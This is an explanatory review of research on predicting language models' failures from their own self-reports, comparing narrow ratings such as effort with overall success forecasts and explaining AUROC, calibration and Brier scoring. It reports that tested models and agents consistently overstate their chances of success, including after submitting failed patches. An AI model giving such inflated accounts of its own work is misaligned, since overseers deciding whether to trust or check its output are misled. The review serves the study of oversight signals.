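# Do narrow self-reports predict an AI model's failures better than overall self-forecasts?

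## Three ways to predict a failure, and how predictions are scored

Failure prediction means estimating how likely an AI model is to get a particular question or job wrong. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code in reply to a prompt. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, so anyone deciding whether to trust an answer, check it or give the job to a person needs some other signal. An easy way to get one is to ask the model about its own work. Its replies are useful for prediction as long as they correlate with success and failure, whether or not they come from real self-knowledge.

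The simplest way to predict a model's failure is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models Python programming problems, told them not to solve the problems yet, and asked "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?" The model had to reply with only a percentage. A single number that covers everything that might go right or wrong is an *overall forecast*. A rating from 1 to 10 of how confident the model is in its answer is a less precise forecast of the same kind.

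A *narrow report* answers a more specific question about the model or the task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let the model answer first and then asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, "how much effort did you expend to answer the provided question". They also asked about ability and understanding, and asked about confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings. Because the effort question does not mention success, anyone who uses the rating to predict failure has to assume that more effort means failure is more likely. That assumption could be wrong for a given model or kind of task.

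With a *fitted predictor*, nobody has to interpret the model's replies at all. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, put some fifty yes/no questions to a model after it had answered, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and recorded the probability that the model gave to the word "yes" each time. Those probabilities, z₁ to z_d, went into a logistic regression, a formula that weights each one and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

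P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d))

The researchers fit the weights b on past questions for which they already know whether the model was right. Some of the follow-up questions, such as "Can you create images?", have nothing to do with the task. Although the answer is useless as testimony, the probability of "yes" can still help as a feature if it happens to differ between right answers and wrong ones. Features can also come from the wording of the task or from the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a prompt. A predictor that uses activations is called a *probe*.

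The three methods overlap. The fifty-odd features used by Sam and colleagues include replies to "Do you think your answer is correct?", which are overall forecasts, and a regression could also use effort ratings as inputs.

### What differs besides the wording

Timing is the most visible difference. A *pre-task* question comes before the attempt, and a *post-task* question comes after the answer. Barkan and colleagues' question above is pre-task. The effort question is post-task, though Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a version that asks how much effort the model will need. The model has more to go on after the task, because it is describing finished work instead of guessing about future work. But only a pre-task question can help avoid an attempt that would fail.

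Reasoning models write out long hidden working before they reply, so a model asked for a forecast can solve the whole problem first and then report a result it already has. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their single-step tests by setting the budget for hidden reasoning to zero.

Timing also determines what a forecast estimates. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that before any reasoning the model has only the prompt to go on, so it can sensibly estimate only the share of repeated attempts at that prompt that would succeed. After it has reasoned its way to an answer, it can estimate whether that particular answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The perfect pre-task forecast is 60% on every attempt, while the perfect post-task forecast is 100% on the six correct attempts and 0% on the four wrong ones. An experiment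 that compares pre-task forecasts with post-task ratings is therefore comparing estimates of two different things, and the post-task ratings can in principle score better.

The three methods also differ in their need for labelled outcomes. An overall forecast needs none. A narrow report needs a direction (does high effort mean success or failure?) and a rule for converting it to a probability, if one is wanted. A fitted predictor needs labels for training. Sam and colleagues used up to 5,000 questions per dataset, and 1,000 for the more expensive models. Labels give a fitted predictor an advantage even if its features are no better. For example, a regression can correct for the fact that the model fails half the time, while a raw percentage from an overconfident model stays uncorrected. A fair comparison would therefore use a regression fitted to overall confidence alone as the baseline.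 Picking the best of several ratings after seeing which one worked also uses labels, though to a small extent.

### Eight questions

To illustrate what the usual scores measure, suppose a model answers eight questions, gets four right and four wrong, and then rates its confidence and its effort from 1 to 10.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
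| Confidence | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Effort | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The most common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Four successes and four failures make 16 pairs. On confidence, the success has the higher rating in 10 pairs, ties in 5 and has the lower rating in 1 (question C, at 8, against question E, at 9). That makes 12.5 out of 16, or 0.78. For effort, the scale is reversed, so a lower rating counts as predicting success. The success has the lower effort rating in 15 pairs, and C and G tie at 5, which makes 15.5 out of 16, or 0.97.

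Eight questions are far too few to conclude anything from. Changing the model's confidence on question E from 9 to 6 would alone raise the AUROC of confidence to 0.94.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Any rescaling that keeps the order, such as squaring every rating or subtracting three from each, leaves the 16 comparisons unchanged. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing ratings on different scales, but it also means that AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. The average confidence in the table is 8.4, which is naturally read as 84%, while the model got 50% right.

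### Whether the percentages mean what they say

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. The standard measure, *expected calibration error*, groups similar forecasts into bins and averages the gap between mean forecast and success rate across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. In the example, dividing confidence by ten gives four forecasts of 90% with three successes (75%), three forecasts of 80% with one success (33%), and one forecast of 70% with no success (0%). The weighted average gap is 0.34.

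A low calibration error means little by itself. A model that was right half the time and always gave 50% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would give no hint which answers were wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder case of this in small open models. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among repeated answers, but only half the power to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

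The Brier score catches both faults. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration error in this formula uses the square of each bin's gap, whereas the expected calibration error uses its absolute value. Resolution is the weighted average of (success rate in the bin − overall success rate)². It is large when groups of questions with different forecasts also have very different success rates. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no forecast can change it. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal, as they are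 below.

| Forecast | Average | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ÷ 10 | 84% | 0.78 | 0.338 | 0.154 | 0.073 | 0.331 |
| Effort as 1 − rating ÷ 10 | 49% | 0.97 | 0.238 | 0.079 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| Effort, lowest rating = 100%, highest = 0% | 58% | 0.97 | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.188 | 0.095 |
| Effort as in the second row, halved | 24% | 0.97 | 0.369 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.254 |
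| Always 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

Used directly as a probability, confidence has a worse Brier score than a forecast of 50% every time, even though it sorts the answers better than chance. The three effort rows contain the same eight ratings and differ only in how the ratings were converted into probabilities. AUROC and resolution are the same in all three rows, but the calibration error ranges from well below that of confidence to above it. Depending on the conversion, the same model looks roughly right on average, slightly overconfident or badly underconfident.

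The claim that "effort is well calibrated" therefore depends on both the effort ratings and the rule that converts them to probabilities. Nothing in the model's output equates an effort of 3 with a 70% chance of success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use the rule in the third row, known as min-max scaling, and acknowledge that the result is a proxy for a probability. They also apply it to confidence. In the example, this would turn a confidence of 7 into 0% and a 9 into 100%, cutting the average overconfidence from 34 points to 19 even though the model's answers are unchanged. Claims about the AUROC or resolution of a narrow report are better founded than claims about its calibration. However, resolution does not penalise a rating that runs in the wrong direction, because it depends only on differences between the groups' success rates.

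Another common measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², shows how much one rating adds to another. It starts from a logistic regression and its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression gave to what actually happened. Then

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the ratings) / (log-likelihood with the base rate alone)

A pseudo-R² of 0 means no improvement on forecasting the base rate every time, and 1 means certainty about the correct outcome on every question. In the example, the base rate alone gives −5.55 and a regression on confidence gives −4.22, so the pseudo-R² is 0.24. Adding effort brings it towards 0.75, so effort contributes about 0.51 beyond confidence. Confidence adds nothing beyond effort, because effort leaves only C and G undecided and both have a confidence of 8.

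These figures overstate how well effort predicts failure, because the regression is fitted and scored on the same eight questions. On such data an extra rating can never lower the pseudo-R², so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also test whether the increase is significant. The regression estimates from the labels whether higher effort predicts success or failure, without anyone having to specify it beforehand, so the narrow report is being scored as a small fitted predictor.

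### Mixing easy tasks with hard ones

Benchmarks often mix different kinds of questions, and the mixing alone can produce a high AUROC. For example, a model might get nine of ten spelling questions right but only one of ten proofs, and rate its confidence at 9 on every spelling question and 5 on every proof. Within each type, every pair of a success and a failure ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and the ratings don't help identify which answers are wrong. When all twenty questions are pooled, there are 100 such pairs. In 81 of them, a correct spelling is paired with a failed proof, and the correct spelling has the higher rating. Another 18 pairs are within one type and tie. In the remaining pair, the failed spelling has a higher rating than the correct proof. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90.

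Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both members come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.18. Bulut's groups are repeated attempts by one model at one problem, and λ is usually very small for groups like these. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs combined attempts at different questions. If each question is attempted only once, λ is zero.

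How fine the groups should be depends on the claim being tested. A forecast based only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a predictor that used only task difficulty and scored 0.945 pooled across tasks and 0.5 within task. Within-question AUROC is the right test for a post-task rating that supposedly reflects how a particular attempt went, but it is unfair to a pre-task forecast, which should be judged against the success rate over repeated attempts.

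*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that pooling can also lower the AUROC. If a model reports low confidence on an easy type of task and high confidence on a hard one, the pooled AUROC can fall below the AUROC for every single type. Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two ratings. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, found 66 comparisons in which one method had the higher AUROC within each of four tasks but the lower AUROC under some mixture of them. They also qualify the rule about rescaling. Applying one order-preserving rescaling to all the ratings does not change the pooled AUROC, but applying a separate one to each task can.

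Pooling tasks can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on one kind of task can cancel underconfidence on another within the same confidence bin. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a pooled calibration error of 0.034 but errors as high as 0.193 on single datasets, though the worst of these had few questions.

The pooled figure is still useful to someone who will apply one cut-off to every task, because that person needs comparisons across tasks. Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend averaging the within-task figures only when the ratings will be used to rank answers within a task. But the choice of figure can change whether effort or confidence appears to predict failures better. If a model reports more effort on mathematics than on trivia, and fails more often at mathematics, effort will do well in a pooled comparison even if it can't distinguish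 failed proofs from correct ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues pool eight domains in their main AUROC figures because, they argue, the kind of question a general-purpose assistant will get next is unknown. They also report results by domain.

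## Why splitting a judgement could help or hurt

For about a century, psychologists have compared overall judgements with judgements built from parts, with doctors, counsellors and admissions officers as the judges. Their experiments involve two changes: breaking the judgement into components, and using a formula instead of a person to combine them. Someone who asks a model for an effort rating and uses it as it stands makes only the first change, so it matters which change produced the gains in human judgement.

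### Judges and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules make better predictions about people. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule was at least as accurate as the expert in all of the roughly 20 studies that had compared them by 1954. It also summarises a later analysis of 136 studies, in which the rule was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as 60% versus 50% correct.

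In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula, and more. For example, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about hobbies and home life. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high-school record, yet it predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

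This is strong evidence for using formulas but weak evidence for splitting a judgement. The aptitude scores and school grades existed before the experiment began, and the counsellors saw them too. The counsellors differed from the formulas mainly in how they combined the scores and grades.

One advantage of a formula is that it is consistent. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) measured how much this helps. In the data it analyzed, 29 clinical psychologists had each used 11 questionnaire scores to rate 861 patients as more likely psychotic or more likely neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the corresponding psychologist's ratings did.

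Replacing a psychologist with a linear copy raised the average correlation with the diagnosis only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. A linear copy removes random inconsistency, but it also removes any sound judgement that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg's averages imply that the first effect was about +0.07 and the second about −0.05. The psychologists knew something that their formulas missed, but their inconsistency reduced accuracy slightly more than this knowledge improved it. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35, and a linear copy of that average was no improvement (0.33). Averaging might also help a language model's overall forecast. If the forecast varies from one request to the next, averaging several forecasts would remove some of the noise without asking narrower questions.

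Goldberg's formulas needed no outcome data, but they did need a judge to copy. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also removed the need for a judge by putting the components on a common scale and adding them with equal weights. In one comparison, students predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades. The equally weighted sum correlated at 0.60, and a regression correlated at 0.57 when tested on students outside the data used to fit it. For Goldberg's 861 patients, however, the regression did better than equal weights, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34.

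Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at integrating it. The best illustration is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors scored several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' feature scores did predict survival time. This method is very close to asking a model for narrow reports and then fitting a predictor to them. The study is also evidence against the idea that answering narrow questions first will improve the overall answer by itself, since the doctors had just scored the features when they gave their uninformative overall ratings.

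A formula can also work on a judge's impressions when there are no labels to set its weights. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of 343 patients with schizophrenia, in which a 30-item scale predicted the outcome of electroshock therapy. Some items were highly subjective, and each item was weighted by the importance earlier studies had given it. The scale put about 81% of patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff's overall judgement.

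Daniel Kahneman is the best-known advocate of splitting as such. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends a procedure for business decisions based on structured job interviews, in which the interviewer must rate several key traits before making a final evaluation. One purpose is "basically to delay intuition", Kahneman said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald, because an early overall impression can influence every judgement that follows. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) recounts how Kahneman tried this in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where interviewers scored recruits on six traits before giving an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted performance better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the delayed overall rating did about as well as the sum. This supports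 splitting more directly than Einhorn's study does, although the new interviews also asked different questions, which may account for part of the improvement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for confidence last, so the confidence ratings they collected should already include any benefit from the delay.

Asher Koriat's *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993) suggests why an overall feeling can mislead. Koriat argued that when people feel they know an answer they can't yet recall, the feeling depends on how much partial information comes to mind and how easily, not on inspecting the missing memory. The information doesn't have to be correct. The feeling is usually a good guide because most of what comes to mind is right, but it fails on questions that bring plausible errors to mind. Koriat's theory does not involve splitting a judgement or using a formula. If something similar holds for language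 models, a separate question about familiarity might reveal a cue that the overall forecast uses badly. But if both answers depend on the same cue, the answer about familiarity will mostly repeat the overall forecast.

### What a second rating adds

A simple statistical model shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose an AI gives two ratings after each answer, and each rating follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among successes and among failures. The separation d₁ is the first rating's average among successes minus its average among failures, and d₂ is the same difference for the second rating. The correlation r between the ratings, within successes and within failures, measures how much the two ratings share the same errors.

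A single rating with separation d has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between a random success's rating and a random failure's rating. A weighted sum of the two ratings, with weights w₁ and w₂, has the separation

(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2·r·w₁·w₂)

This is largest when w₁ is proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ and w₂ to d₂ − r·d₁. The best achievable separation D is then given by

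D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²), with AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

With enough labelled data, a logistic regression finds these weights.

| Separations | Correlation r | AUROC of the first rating alone | AUROC of the plain average | AUROC with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

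In the first row the two ratings are equally good and make unrelated errors, which partly cancel out. In the second row they share most of their errors, so the second rating adds almost nothing. Narrow reports about competence may be closer to the second row. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that their models' ratings fell into two groups, one for competence (effort, ability and understanding) and one for feelings such as pleasantness, and ratings within a group tend to move together.

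In the third row, the second rating is nearly useless alone, with an AUROC of 0.56, and averaging it with the first gives a lower AUROC than the first alone. Yet the best weights raise the AUROC to 0.78, almost as much as a second good rating with independent errors would. Those weights are in the ratio 0.64 to −0.44, so the formula subtracts the weak rating even though that rating is slightly higher for successes.

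Suppose the first rating is confidence and the second is how pleasant the model found the task. Some questions might raise all of the model's ratings for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is right. Confidence would then reflect both real evidence and this optimism, while pleasantness would reflect almost only the optimism. Subtracting some of the pleasantness rating therefore removes much of the optimism from confidence. With the weights above, the gap between successes and failures shrinks by about a sixth, from 0.51 to 0.42, but the standard deviation of the errors shrinks by about two fifths, from 0.64 to 0.39. A confidence of 8 is then a better sign on an unpleasant task than on a pleasant one. The correction only helps with optimism that varies between questions, because shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change AUROC.

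The formula for D² can be rearranged to show exactly what the second rating contributes:

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The last term is zero when d₂ equals r·d₁. If d₁ and r are both 0.8, this happens at d₂ = 0.64, an AUROC of 0.67. A second rating at that level would add nothing to confidence, whereas the much weaker one in the table adds a lot. The AUROC of a narrow report is therefore a poor guide to how much the report adds to an overall forecast.

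Plain averaging is more demanding, because it improves on the better rating only if d₂/d₁ exceeds √(2(1 + r)) − 1. The second rating needs at least 41% of the first one's separation when their errors are unrelated, and at least 90% when r is 0.8. Dawes found that the exact weights hardly matter as long as none of them changes sign, but in the third row one does. Without labels, few people would think to subtract a rating that is higher for successes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that averaging all their ratings predicted failure worse than confidence did, while fitted combinations predicted it better. This agrees with the third row, but it would also happen if some ratings were good and others useless.

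### What a list of questions leaves out

The main argument for the overall forecast is that it can use information that none of the listed questions cover. In Meehl's example, a statistical table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict a chance near zero, but the table doesn't account for broken legs. Similarly, a programming task might be familiar, require little effort and suit the model's abilities, but be impossible because a file is missing. The missing file is directly relevant to a question about success but might not affect an effort rating.

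Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things but wanted to count how often they are right when they do. If experts who override the table are wrong more often than the table, their exceptions should not count for much. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this into a general argument. Take all the questions with identical features. Any forecast based only on those features must give them all the same probability p. If a share q of them succeed, their average Brier score is

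q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p²

which is lowest at p = q. The best forecast is therefore the success rate of each group, and Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition" when both use the same data and average performance decides.

The overall forecast may reflect information that the narrow reports lack, so the argument does not show that narrow reports beat it. The argument does suggest using the overall forecast as one of the features. Adding a feature divides the groups more finely, which cannot make the best possible forecast worse. With unlimited labelled data, the best combination that includes confidence therefore cannot rank answers worse than confidence alone. The rearranged formula for the two-rating model shows this, because its extra term is a square divided by a positive number and so is never negative. A fitted formula could still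 rank answers worse than confidence alone if its form is wrong, because a logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the outcomes, not the AUROC.

In practice, there are too few labels to observe the success rate for every combination of ratings. Seven ratings from 1 to 10 have ten million possible combinations, so a regression has to assume some regular pattern. Dawes explains that linear formulas work well when a higher value of each component goes with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other components. Effort may not meet this condition, because a low rating could mean that the question was easy or that the model gave up early, and a single weight cannot represent both.

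Dawes also gives a rule of thumb that ordinary regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per component before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. That would be 105 to 140 labelled answers for seven ratings, and 750 to 1,000 for the fifty or so follow-up questions used by Sam and colleagues, whose training sets were at least about that large. Methods that keep the weights from becoming extreme may need fewer. With a few dozen labels, though, a regression can easily give a useless rating a large weight and rank answers worse than confidence alone would. An overall forecast avoids this risk because it needs no labels.

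Even with plenty of labels, the fitted weights can fail if the tasks change. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the cases they apply to change, which is why technology companies constantly retrain theirs. Suppose someone fits the weights on tasks like those in the third row of the table, then uses them on tasks like those in the second row, where the second rating is as good as the first. The AUROC falls to 0.61, below the 0.71 of either rating alone, because the formula still subtracts the second rating, which is informative on these tasks. Replacing the model with a new version carries the same risk, since the labelled successes and failures all come from the old one.

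## Asking for one overall probability of success

An overall forecast takes one short question and no labels, so narrow reports are only useful if they predict failures better than it does or add something to it. How hard that is depends on the kind of mistake the overall forecast makes. Rescaling can correct a forecast that is uniformly too optimistic, but not one that ranks tasks poorly. Experiments on self-forecasts usually report the optimism first, but the ranking matters more for a comparison with effort or difficulty ratings.

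### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic's language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper measured two probabilities, one after the model answered and one before.

To measure P(True), the researchers first had the model answer a question, then pasted its answer into a new prompt and asked whether this "proposed answer" was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its reply. The model never writes a percentage, so measuring P(True) requires access to its output probabilities.

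Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they apparently taught the models how to use the scale but not much about which answers were wrong. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size found it easier to judge answers from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

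Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, gave badly calibrated, overconfident probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Dividing the logarithms of the odds by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. With two options, this adjustment lowers a probability of 95% to 76%.

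P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label. P(IK) therefore comes from a trained output, not from a forecast the model states in words. The researchers also tried training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in steps of ten percent, but early experiments showed no major gains. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, note that trained estimates generally beat prompting alone.

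The results for the 52-billion-parameter model show that good ranking and accurate scale do not always occur together. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
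| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model trained only on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its Brier score was not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Training on more tasks, including arithmetic, cut the Brier score by more than three quarters, while the AUROC was already high and had little room to rise. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every item a low probability and was also poor at ranking them. P(IK) tended to be too low on unfamiliar tasks.

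### Rewording the request

Later researchers tried to get better percentages by changing the prompt. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model reasons before it gives its confidence. With a top-k prompt, it gives several candidate answers and a probability for each, so it has to leave some probability for answers other than its first choice. With a multi-step prompt, it gives a confidence for each step of the solution, and the overall confidence is the product of these, so five steps at 95% give 77%.

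Lowering confidence doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of right solutions above wrong ones. For example, multiplying step confidences lowers the forecast for every long solution, right or wrong, which improves the ranking only if long solutions fail more often.

### Forecasts before a programming task

Barkan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of plain pre-task forecasts. They asked each model for a forecast on each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had it attempt each task. They warned the models that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

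Most of the models could sort the tasks better than chance, but more capable models were not reliably better at it. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC appeared to rise, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. For a comparison with people, Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models had similar AUROC values and generally sorted as well as humans or better.

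*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports a more favourable trend from tests that check whether a model can act on its own confidence, without asking for self-reports. Frontier models released since early 2024 did increasingly well on these tests. Both results could be true if newer models have more usable information about their chances of success than their stated percentages reflect. If so, a better question might draw out more of it, which is the reason for trying narrow reports.

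In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it failed, and it could see all its earlier contracts and results. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and covered all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. For two models released later, they replaced tasks that no longer met these criteria. With such extreme tasks, a good sense of how hard a task is for models in general would be enough to predict success, without any special self-knowledge.

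Suppose a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of those it can't. Half the contracts are of each kind, so its expected profit per contract in dollars is

½·a − ½·b

A model optimistic enough to accept every contract earns nothing on average, however well its percentages rank the tasks. Declining every contract also earns nothing, while perfect foresight earns an average of 50 cents a contract. To profit from its ranking, the model has to decline the tasks it rates least likely to succeed. Even then, the ranking's accuracy limits its earnings. In the bell-curve model used earlier for two ratings, an AUROC of 0.70 with the best possible cut-off gives a = 0.64 and b = 0.36, or about 14 cents a contract.

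GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, which was the right proportion, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at ranking contracts by their chance of success, and several smaller models got worse at it. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, although it had been failing half the time and the instructions described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

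The decisions followed the percentages closely. For each model, Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly all the decisions from a single rule: accept if the stated chance is above a cut-off, which may depend on the profit so far. If p is the cut-off, a model that maximises expected utility must be indifferent there, so

p × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − p) × (cost of losing $1)

A cut-off of 50% would weigh gains and losses equally, while a cut-off of 75% would count a lost dollar three times as much as a gained one. The researchers found that all the models were risk averse in this sense. But a model that acts on its own "80%" as if it were 60% would make the same choices. Under either explanation, a high cut-off partly offsets the optimism in the percentages, much as rescaling them would.

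### Forecasts during and after longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve once the work is under way. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent has to fix a reported problem in a code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It had to estimate its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its solution.

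Of the ten OpenAI and Claude models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Only four had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and their AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the others and eventually reached the same level. Several of them were again much better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success when asked to reflect on the finished solution. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

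Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The forecasts came from a second agent running on the same model as the agent doing the task. The second agent could read the repository but not run code, and it forecast success either before the attempt or after seeing the finished patch. In a variant of the post-task forecast, it had instructions to look for bugs first.

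| Model | Actual success | Mean forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's 55-point gap is large, but the AUROC results are more concerning. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank tasks by their chance of success. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, even though they had more information afterward. This difference may be due to chance, because with only 100 tasks the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the model reviewing it. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success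 beforehand because the task required a setting name that it couldn't look up. It raised its forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

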